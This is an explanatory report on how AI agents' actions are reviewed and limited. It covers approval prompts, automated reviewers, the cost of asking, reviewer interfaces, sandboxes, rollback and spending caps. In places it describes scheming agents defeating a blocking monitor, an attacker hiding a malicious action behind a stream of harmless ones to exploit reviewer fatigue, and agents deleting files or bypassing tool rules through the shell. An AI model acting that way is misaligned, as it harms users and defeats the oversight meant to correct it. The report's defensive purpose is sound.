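Auto-review refused 0.9% of the requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Some of those refusals may have been right, since people approve dangerous requests too, so 0.9% isn't quite a false alarm rate. A company also can't choose between the two products by comparing OpenAI's 90.3% catch rate with Anthropic's 83%, because OpenAI invented its overeager cases and Anthropic collected real ones.

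Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look innocent or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. In October, *Lessons From Red-teaming Auto-review, OpenAI's Blocking Monitor* (monika_j and Occhipinti, 2026) reported 11 ways a misaligned agent could defeat Codex's protections, and OpenAI has since fixed several of them. For its own long-running agents, OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing and other safeguards.

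### Do the agent and the reviewer miss the same things?

Claude Code's reviewer is normally a Claude model checking another Claude model, and Auto-review is itself a Codex agent. If the agent misreads "clean up the PR", a reviewer with similar training may misread it the same way. The pattern of misses Anthropic found is consistent with this worry.

Separating the reviewer from the agent helps to some extent. The agent has to finish the task, so it has a reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should go ahead. A human approver wouldn't necessarily catch what the reviewer misses, since the paid testers caught only 5% of the commands that Anthropic's reviewer missed.

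Using a reviewer model from another company doesn't help if both models lack the same fact. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to run "make clean" to remove old build files. What the command deletes depends on instructions in a file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes only the build files, and in another it deletes the source code as well, so a reviewer that reads only the command can't tell whether the source code will be deleted.

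One test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and an OpenAI model replaced Claude Code's usual reviewer. Even though the agent and reviewer came from different companies, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm under auto mode.

Wu and colleagues then kept both models but changed what the reviewer could see. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what changes, and shows the reviewer a short report before deciding whether to keep the result. Harm fell to 6.9%. The system blocked only 2.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

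The result probably understates how well auto mode works with Anthropic's own models, and Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and this set of tasks. Still, changing the evidence made a very large difference with the same reviewing model. As with Grigorev's deleted database, the command didn't contain the fact the reviewer needed.

Caper's method suits the invoice agent's spreadsheets better than its payments, because the company can try an edit on a copy of the ledger and undo it, but can't try out a $10,000 payment to a supplier.

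### Who answers for the approval?

If a model approves an email that leaks a supplier's prices, no person has decided to send that email. The accountant started the agent, an administrator left auto mode on, and Anthropic wrote the default rules. Had the accountant approved the email, the company would know who made the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users that their reviewers don't guarantee safety, so a company would be unwise to assume that either will take responsibility if its reviewer approves a harmful action.

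A person's name on an approval may not be worth much, though, if that person rarely reads the requests. As with Uber's test driver, the company would have someone to blame, but an accident would be no less likely.

Automated reviewers can also leave a better record than a human approver's click. Auto-review gives a reason for each decision, and Codex saves transcripts of the reviews by default. After a leak, the company could find out why the reviewer allowed the email and change the reviewer's written policy for every agent at once. That doesn't settle who should compensate the supplier, but the company could at least make one person responsible for the policy and have them measure the reviewer's catch rate with planted actions, as it would for a human approver.

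Even Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. People caught few of the dangerous commands in its own test, but those commands appeared among routine prompts. A person who reviews two production changes a week has a better chance of reading them properly.

Users also know what they meant, which the reviewer has to guess. When the reviewer misjudged a deletion, it had usually recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user wanted it, a question the user can often answer at once. Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure this advantage because the testers weren't working on their own projects.

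## When should an agent stop and ask, and what should the person be shown?

An agent should ask for approval when the harm that the question is likely to prevent would cost more than the interruption. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the reviewer's catch rate and c the cost of interrupting the reviewer. Asking pays when:

p × L × d > c

Suppose the invoice agent is about to make a payment that has a 0.1% chance of losing the company $10,000, so the expected loss is $10. Asking an accountant to approve it takes two minutes, which costs $2 at $60 an hour. An accountant who catches 80% of bad payments saves the company an average of $8 per prompt, so the agent should ask. If the accountant catches only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the average saving is $1.36 and the company loses 64 cents per prompt.

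A risk matrix covers only p and L. The other two quantities depend on who answers the prompt and how long they take, so asking about the same payment can be worthwhile in one office but not in another.

The company will rarely know p, but often doesn't need a precise figure. The table shows how likely harm must be for a $2 prompt to pay for itself.

| Loss if the action is harmful | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 13.6% |
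|---|---|---|
| $20 (mislabelled ledger entry) | 1 in 8 | About 3 in 4 |
| $300 (small duplicate invoice) | 1 in 120 | 1 in 20 |
| $10,000 (large duplicate invoice) | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 680 |
| $1,000,000 (leaked prices) | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 68,000 |

The accountant shouldn't have to approve ledger entries unless the agent gets more than an eighth of them wrong. For an email that could leak a supplier's prices, it's worth asking even an inattentive accountant, unless the risk of a leak is below 1 in 68,000. The company would need to see about 200,000 harmless emails in a row to be confident that the risk is that low.

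This is a good argument for IMDA's checkpoints before irreversible actions, which apply regardless of how likely a loss is. If the possible loss is big enough, almost any plausible probability of it justifies stopping to ask. The argument is much weaker for small payments, which IMDA's rule also covers.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

The rule is a simple case of the approach in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Horvitz worked on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

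Horvitz compared the options by their expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If q is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is:

q × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − q) × (value of an unwanted action)

The expected utilities of asking and of doing nothing have the same form. Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one. This produces two thresholds for q. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, acts above the higher one, and asks between them.

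Suppose sending an email is worth $50 to the company if the accountant wants it sent and costs $10,000 if not. Asking the accountant costs $2 and always gets the right answer. The agent should drop the email without asking if the chance that the accountant wants it sent is below 4%, send it without asking if the chance is above 99.98%, and ask otherwise.

The thresholds also depend on what the user is doing. Horvitz noted that an unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher probability that the action is wanted before it acts. Failing to provide a wanted service is worse when the user is in a hurry, so the threshold should then be lower. Horvitz's users also spent more time on long messages before they wanted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

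LookOut's mistakes were mild, usually no worse than opening an unwanted calendar window. Horvitz's equations also have no separate term for a wrong answer from the user, which was reasonable because people know whether they want to schedule a meeting. But someone who approves an agent's payment may not know it is fraudulent, so the rule for agents needs a catch rate.

### What the simple rule leaves out

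People also reject harmless actions. If f is the false alarm rate and b is the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless action, asking pays when:

p × L × d > c + (1 − p) × f × b

In Yan's experiment, people who approved every action refused about 6% of the necessary ones. If the accountant does the same and each wrongly refused payment costs the company $100 in late fees and phone calls, these refusals cost about $6 per prompt. That cancels the $6 gain from an accountant who catches 80% of bad payments.

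Each prompt may also leave the person less attentive to later ones. If prompts caused the catch rate of Anthropic's testers to fall from 17% to 5%, the accountant's catch rate might fall by the same 12 percentage points. The expected loss from each of the invoice agent's 20 emails is $4,500, so that fall would cost $540 per email, or $10,800 a month. A prompt about a routine ledger entry could therefore cost much more than $2.

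Errors that cause further errors are a reason for an agent to ask more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose actions all carry the same risk, with a reviewer who prevents all harm from the actions they review. If errors don't spread, the company should review every action when the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise review none. If unreviewed errors do spread, it can be best to review some actions even when the expected harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the book's example, the harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. This supports spot checks on the agent's ledger entries, although the model gives the accountant no basis for choosing which entries to check.

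An agent may be able to answer its own question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that lack a piece of information and can either search for it or ask a person who also answers other agents' questions. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's records contain a supplier's delivery terms, and that a search finds them half the time if they are there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance.

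They also split the cost of a question into notifying the person, getting an answer and waiting for it. An agent with other work to do should often ask early, because the person can answer while the agent carries on. If the agent finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question. When several agents are waiting, the best order for answering them depends on all their questions, so no agent can work out its own priority alone. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask.

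These questions were requests for missing facts, and the model assumes that every answer is correct. The results are useful for reducing interruptions but don't show how to catch a dangerous action.

### Placing checkpoints to save time

A long task raises a further problem, because a check at one point affects how useful the next one will be. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the checkpoints that minimise the total time a user needs to get a task done correctly. They began by watching eight people supervise agents that booked travel, filled shopping carts, edited images, processed invoices and played a cooking game. When something went wrong, people usually followed the same cycle:

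1. **Confirm:** look at the result and decide whether it is right.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from there.

Checking rarely makes steps 2 and 4 longer, since the user has to search more steps and the agent has to redo more of them. Checking often means spending more time on step 1. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right, and the next check is at step j. The expected time to finish the task is then:

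T(i, j) = C(j) + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ Q(i, m) × [D(i, m) + F(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, at which the first error could occur. The terms mean:

- **C(j):** the time to confirm the result at step j
- **P(i, j):** the chance that all the steps from i + 1 to j are right
- **Q(i, m):** the chance that the first error is at step m
- **D(i, m):** the time to inspect the steps up to m
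- **F(m):** the time to explain the correction
- **R(m, j):** the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j
- **V(x):** the shortest expected time to finish when everything up to step x is right

A computer can solve this by starting at the last step, which always has a check, and working backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every earlier step.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents on shopping, image editing and the cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the model assumed that agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right. Tasks took an average of 228.86 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.54% less than the 264.70 seconds they took with checks only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the model's checkpoints.

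Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. The checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29% when the error was early and 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error was late. This fits the finding that the error behind a failed run typically occurs 18% of the way through. The saving in practice may be smaller than 13.54% because every trial in the main comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates in the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks on those runs only add time.

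The participants misjudged how often they needed to check. They wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed simple, such as filling a shopping cart, even though agents often failed at them.

For the invoice company, the main problem with this model is that it minimises only time. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99% right. By then the invoice agent would already have sent its emails. So as agents improve, the schedule that saves the most time may put the only check after the harm has been done. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

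The model also assumes that users find the error once they look for it. In the earlier study with eight people, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 runs.

### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put the decline in attention into the decision itself. The study is a simulation in which no person reviewed anything. An imaginary reviewer answers an agent's requests one after another, and the chance of catching a danger at request number n is:

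r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them hard to judge. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases, and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a chosen cutoff went to the imaginary reviewer, and the others ran automatically. Lowering the cutoff sent more actions to the reviewer, which made the system safer at first and then less safe.

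| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangers that got through at that share | Dangers that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As Turan says, the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Nobody has fitted the formula to real reviewers of agents' actions, and it unrealistically assumes that a reviewer starts out perfect. So the company shouldn't use 64% as a target.

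The peak also depends on how well the scores separate dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the scores were useless, asking about everything would be safest even in Turan's model, because a tired reviewer still catches 20% of dangerous actions, while automatic approval catches none. A company should therefore stop asking about file reads only if it has reason to think they are safe.

Fatigue could also help an attacker. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the system asked about 88% of routine actions, an attack hidden behind 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it asked about only 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, however, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

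A more basic difficulty is that reviewers may not agree on what counts as dangerous. In Turan's paper, a language model labelled the 125 actions three times, as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 out of 1. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. But a catch rate depends on which actions are counted as dangerous, so the company should write down what it wants stopped before it measures how well the accountant stops it.

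### What to show the reviewer

The company can also improve the catch rate by changing what the prompt contains. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, who each approved or denied 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and some of these were cumulative violations, like the file of raw invoice rows for the auditor.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. The simplest showed a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of earlier events. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but linked them together and stated the combined effect just above the approve and deny buttons.

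| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, linked and summarised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the extra benefit of linking them is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the linked version reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people did equally badly with both versions, making 7 harmful approvals out of 30 with each.

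In the auditor's case, the linked version showed the reviewer that "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this was a violation by comparing it with the user's instruction, which appeared word for word at the top of the screen, and could open the events behind the statement. The facts came from a record of what the agent had done, because the agent's own description might be wrong.

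Whether the linked version is worth its cost depends on the stakes. It raised the catch rate to 75.8%, from 45.0% with the short description. For a payment with an expected loss of $10, that increase is worth about $3.08. The extra 17 seconds cost about 28 cents at the accountant's rate. If a wrongly refused payment costs $50, the extra false alarms cost another $2.92, so the company roughly breaks even. For an email with an expected loss of $4,500, the increase is worth almost $1,400, far more than the added costs.

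People would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests at work, where far fewer than half of all requests are harmful, so the comparison between interfaces is more useful than the percentages.

### What a monitor can decide by itself

The accuracy of the linked summary depends on the monitor that produces it. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately. Of 120 points at which an agent was about to break the user's instructions, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alarms at 120 harmless points.

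The monitor then blocked every action it flagged or couldn't classify. Two small agents faced 120 attacks each. The number that did harm fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

When the monitor compared actions with the user's own instructions, it caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without that comparison, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms. A general warning that an email contains financial data is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether this user allowed this recipient to have the data.

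The monitor also needs a complete record of events. When some were missing, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking the cases it could not decide cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of the missing facts.

This would greatly reduce the number of prompts. The monitor returned "unknown" at 2 of the 120 harmless points, so at that rate the accountant would get about eight questions in a 500-action task. But most of those questions would still be about harmless actions. If one action in 1,000 is a violation, an "unknown" verdict raises the chance of a violation only to about 0.3%, so the accountant would still have to look for a rare danger.

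### When clearer displays mislead

A clearer record can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this by having staff at a large technology company check answers that a browser agent had found online. Each of their three studies had only 12 participants, so the results are rough.

In the second study, participants saw summaries of finished tasks in different formats. When the agent's answer was wrong, they recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. The flowchart made this worse because it hid errors in how the agent carried out each step.

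The third study tested an improved checklist that linked every item to the agent's log and screenshots. Participants who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new design and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new design and 72.9% with the old one, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful difference. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the new design, averaging 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

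In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the linked summary than with the plain log. The difference may be due to where the displays got their information. The checklist relied on the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues' display used an independent record, and the summaries in their user study were correct. They haven't yet tested whether people notice a wrong summary, and they warn that a confidently stated mistake could cause the automation bias their design is meant to prevent.

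A prompt should therefore contain evidence that could prove the action wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who missed a hidden defect had run tests and looked at outputs, but had never produced the evidence that would have exposed it. For a suspected duplicate invoice, the useful evidence is a list of earlier payments to the same supplier. The agent's statement that the invoice matches an order doesn't help, because both copies of a duplicate match it.

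The person should also be shown any guesses the agent has made. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, six participants had an agent that estimated an aquarium's youth ticket price because it couldn't find the actual price, and only three of them noticed. If the invoice agent has guessed which of two suppliers a payment belongs to, the accountant should see the guess beside the amount.

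### Plans, single actions and final commitments

An agent can ask once it has a plan, before each action, or just before it commits the company to something. A plan is the easiest thing to change, and checking it may catch a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, although a plan also contains more to object to.

A plan can look sensible and still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Letting people edit the plan and take part in its execution helped them fix some errors, but in some tasks their changes made the plan worse. It also didn't make them better at judging when to trust the results, apparently because plausible plans misled them. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far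 weaker than current models, so today's plans would contain fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot.

A plan also can't contain facts that don't exist yet. The step "Send the auditor a summary" looks the same whether the agent later attaches the totals or the raw invoice rows. Approving the plan should settle the agent's goal, but it shouldn't count as permission for every action the agent takes.

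Most single actions aren't worth stopping to ask about. The accountant gains little from approving a file read or a calculation, and an automated reviewer or a monitor can check these at much lower cost.

Standing rules are another way to avoid a prompt for each action, but people seem reluctant to make firm ones. In Yan's experiment, participants who set rules in advance chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They received fewer prompts than people who had to decide on every action, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, 133 did so because a participant approved them when asked. If the company never wants the agent to email price lists outside the firm, it should forbid this outright instead of relying on the accountant to refuse each time.

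An agent has the strongest reason to ask just before a final commitment, such as sending an email, paying a supplier or deleting a database. The possible loss is large, and the agent now has the actual file, amount and recipient, so the person can check those details rather than a plan. If the invoice agent asked about all 20 of its emails and the accountant spent 33 seconds on each, the reviews would take 11 minutes per task. Spending ten seconds on each of the agent's 500 actions would take 83 minutes.

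The approval should cover only what the accountant saw. Hossain and colleagues' system ties each approval to the exact details on the screen and checks again if they change. If the agent adds a second recipient or a column to the attachment after the accountant clicks "approve", it has to ask again.

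## Can severity be limited in advance, so that nobody has to guess it?

Capping the harm an agent can do is often easier than predicting it. If the invoice company's bank refuses any payment by the agent above $300, a duplicate payment costs at most $300, even if the agent misreads the invoice and nobody notices.

The company needs to limit the agent's total spending as well as each payment, because small losses add up. A limit of $3,000 a month, for example, would stop the agent after ten $300 payments. The company still has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes, but a rough estimate is enough to decide whether a $300 payment is worth asking a person to approve.

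Most limits cap some harms and leave others open:

| Limit | What it caps | What it can't cap |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials (passwords and access tokens that open only what the task needs) | Damage to every other system | Misuse of the systems they open |
| Sandbox | Damage to files and networks outside it | Damage to whatever is inside, such as the only copy of a file |
| Spending and rate limits | Money paid, or emails sent per hour | A contract agreed by email, or a secret in a single message |
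| Working on a copy | Wrong edits and deletions | Anything the agent sends while it works |
| Snapshots and rollback | Edits and deletions since the last snapshot | Decisions people have already based on the wrong figures |
| Delayed sending | Messages that someone cancels in time | Messages that nobody checks before the delay ends |
| One commit step at the end (nothing takes effect until then) | All the effects that the software holds back | Errors that the final check misses |

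A rate limit caps the total loss only if someone checks on the agent. An agent limited to ten $300 payments an hour could waste $3,000 before an hourly check, but $45,000 if nobody checks between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m.

Disclosure is the hardest harm to limit, because a company can't take back a price list once a competitor has seen it. A leaked password is less serious if the company changes it before anyone uses it.

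### Restricting what the agent can reach

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, and enforcing this limit in software rather than in the prompt. MSD, the drug company, applies a similar rule to agents built into software it buys. By default, they can act only within their vendor's products.

Narrow credentials might have prevented some expensive accidents. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. A credential that let it read the episodes but not delete them would have prevented the deletion.

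Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose experience IMDA describes, caps how much its payroll agent can pay out in each run. The agent works out salaries, checks expense claims and pays the staff through a single bank transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential stating which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the maximum transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin.

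Secure hardware checks every action against this credential, then blocks and logs any action the credential doesn't allow. The hardware also keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent, which sees only reference codes for employees, so an instruction hidden in an expense claim can't trick the agent into leaking a salary.

If base salaries total $500,000 and the margin is 2%, the transfer can't exceed $510,000. But the ceiling doesn't determine who gets the money. The agent could accept $8,000 in false expense claims, each within the permitted amount, and the transfer might still be under the limit. IMDA doesn't report how many actions the system has blocked or whether any wrong payments got through.

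A person still decides here, but only once a month and about a figure they can look up, which is much easier than approving every step of the calculation.

### Undo and damage confinement

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of this approach for agents in general. People would check what an agent had done instead of what it was about to do, because results are often easier to judge than code. To make that safe, the software offers "undo" where it can and "damage confinement" where it can't.

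GoEX can undo an action in two ways. A model can write a second command that reverses the first, and GoEX tests this reversal on a small mock database. Or the database can keep the change provisional until the user accepts it. The second way is more reliable, but other users may have to wait while a change is provisional.

For actions with no undo, GoEX restricts which accounts the agent can use. A request to "send a Slack message" unlocks the user's Slack account but not their bank account.

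This doesn't prevent the failure in Patil and colleagues' main example, in which a user asks an assistant to email their boss and it sends a sensitive email to the wrong person, because the request itself unlocks the email account. They suggest that a user could let the agent read emails but not send them, but this would also block the email the user wanted to send.

Patil and colleagues also concede that checking the result isn't always best. Tasting a cake is better than checking its recipe, but checking the process may be better for an audit report. The invoice agent's work is closer to an audit, since two wrong ledger entries can cancel out and leave a correct total.

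Rollback was still rare two years later. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works.

### Damaged and leaked files

The best evidence of what happens without such limits comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. Most (205) came from GitHub, where developers report software faults, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

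Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. People seldom post about an agent that didn't damage their files, so the sample can't show how often agents do damage.

It does show that, where the outcome was known, 40% of the harmful cases involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. Agents also reached beyond the project folder in 42% of harmful cases, so restoring a copy of that folder would not have undone all the damage.

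In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting that developers call "YOLO mode". In 31 reports, the user saw a permission prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. The researchers say users turned on automatic approval because there were so many prompts. This is plausible, although someone reporting a deleted folder may not say why they had turned the prompts off.

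Failures of the software's own protections were even more common. In 77 reports, a rule covered one of the agent's tools, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell. A company that wants to prevent deletions therefore has to protect the files themselves, because nobody can list every command an agent could use to delete them.

The researchers built a filesystem called YoloFS to do this. It sits between the agent and the user's real files and holds every change separately until the user accepts it. The agent can see its changes but can't accept them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Nobody can undo reading a password, so YoloFS also pauses commands that try to open certain files and asks the user about each file.

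To test YoloFS, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 ordinary jobs in which a command also did hidden damage. A program for tidying code, for instance, also deleted the documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten cases and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the unexpected changes and reversed them in eight of the 11.

In the remaining three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent thought was normal. YoloFS still held the changes, so the user could have rejected them. The study doesn't show whether a user would have, because a program stood in for the user. A tired reviewer may well make the same mistake as the agent. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easier to spot than it would be at work.

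YoloFS caused little inconvenience. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it, and the average number of permission prompts per task fell from 0.9 to 0.4. The stand-in for the user chose "don't ask again" whenever it could, so a more careful person would probably see more prompts with or without YoloFS. Reading and writing files was about as fast as usual.

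### Holding emails and payments back

Restoring a filesystem can't recall an email that has already been sent. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts an agent's actions by whether they are reversible. An agent booking a holiday reserves the hotel at once, because it can cancel later, perhaps for a fee. *Atomix* holds the confirmation email until the whole booking has succeeded. Meanwhile, the agent receives a notice that the email is queued and carries on.

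In 500 trials where the task failed or a check stopped it, Atomix sent none of the emails. Software that acted first and tried to repair the damage later sent 80% of them. Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in trials where the task succeeded. But when the researchers mislabeled the email tool, 60% of the unwanted emails went out, so this protection depends on someone classifying every tool correctly.

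Atomix leaves checking an email's contents to other software, so it would still send the auditor a file of raw invoice rows if the task finished normally. A task with several payments can also stop halfway. If the first payment goes through and the second fails permanently, Atomix can only record what happened.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole task before anything takes effect. It makes changes on a copy of the files, holds outgoing messages in an outbox and records which data each result came from. It then examines the changes, messages and data together, and can release them, discard them or ask a person. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) similarly treats a whole task as one unit that takes effect only if it meets set conditions.

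In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks before they did harm, while rules modelled on existing protections stopped 14. Chen and colleagues built these tasks around the kinds of violation that Cordon looks for, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. With every request approved, tasks averaged only one request each but took 23% longer.

Their rollback test shows that version control may not undo an agent's failed step. Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the most common version control program, succeeded in none, and a more thorough clean-up succeeded in 12. Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking, and it missed a change to a file's permissions.

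### The invoice agent with three limits

Suppose the invoice company lets the agent write only drafts. A separate program, which the agent can't change, sends a draft after ten minutes if every recipient is on a fixed list and nobody has cancelled it. A draft with any other recipient waits for the accountant. The agent must have no other way to send data out, or it could bypass the list by, for example, uploading a supplier's prices to a website.

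The finance director belongs on the list because the director is allowed to see everything the agent can read, so an email can't reveal anything the director shouldn't know, even if the agent attaches the wrong file. The auditor and the suppliers don't belong on it, because the auditor should receive only the totals and the suppliers may compete with each other.

If 16 of the agent's 20 emails go to colleagues on the list, the accountant has to approve only four. At 33 seconds each, that takes about two minutes per task instead of 11.

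The delay gives the agent time to withdraw its own mistakes. At three seconds per action, the agent can take 200 more actions in ten minutes, and Duan and colleagues found that agents that correct an error typically do so in two or three steps. The delay helps less with mistakes that only a person would notice. If the accountant is at lunch, the email goes out ten minutes later with the mistake still in it.

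With the payment limits and a copy of the ledger as well, the division of work might look like this:

| Action | Limit | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading invoices and bank records | The agent can't change them | No |
| Correcting the ledger | Changes go to a copy | Once per task, to accept the changes |
| Emailing colleagues on the list | Ten-minute delay | No |
| Emailing the auditor, a supplier or anyone new | Drafts only | Yes, for every email |
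| Paying a known supplier up to $300 | $3,000 a month in total | No |
| Making any other payment | The agent can only prepare it | Yes, for every payment |
| Deleting original records | The agent has no permission | Yes, a person has to do it |

These limits cap the payments that nobody approves. They also confine the risk of leaking a supplier's prices to four emails, but they don't cap the cost of a leak. If all of the 9% monthly chance of a $1,000,000 leak comes from those four emails, each has an expected loss of $22,500 and deserves a careful look. An accountant who caught only 13.6% of leaks would leave the company with an expected loss of almost $78,000 a month.

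The company could cap that loss by copying Terminal 3 and keeping the sensitive data away from the agent. The agent can match most payments using the supplier's name, the invoice number and the total. If it never receives the price of each item, it can't reveal those prices in an email.

### How limits fail in practice

An agent that can't see item prices also can't notice when a supplier charges more than the agreed price. Most limits have a drawback like this. Patil and colleagues point out that a company can make an agent safe by giving it no credentials, but then the agent isn't much use. In 41 of the 290 file reports, a sandbox didn't suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs, such as running tests, and others left important files exposed inside them.

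People who find a limit annoying may turn it off. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, disabled its deletion protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. It later deleted 90% of the project.

A sandbox can also bring back permission prompts. In the 11 jobs with hidden damage, Codex ran into its sandbox's restrictions and asked to run the command outside it. The prompt showed the command but not the damage it would do. At the invoice company, someone other than the accountant should therefore control the recipient list, so that a busy accountant can't add a supplier just to get rid of a prompt.

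Limits also need upkeep. If a consultant's address stays on the list after the contract ends, the agent can send confidential figures to an outsider without anyone's approval. Terminal 3 has to declare a new ceiling before every payroll run, and Atomix needs a short piece of code for each type of tool. A company with three tools can manage this easily, but one with hundreds will probably get some settings wrong.

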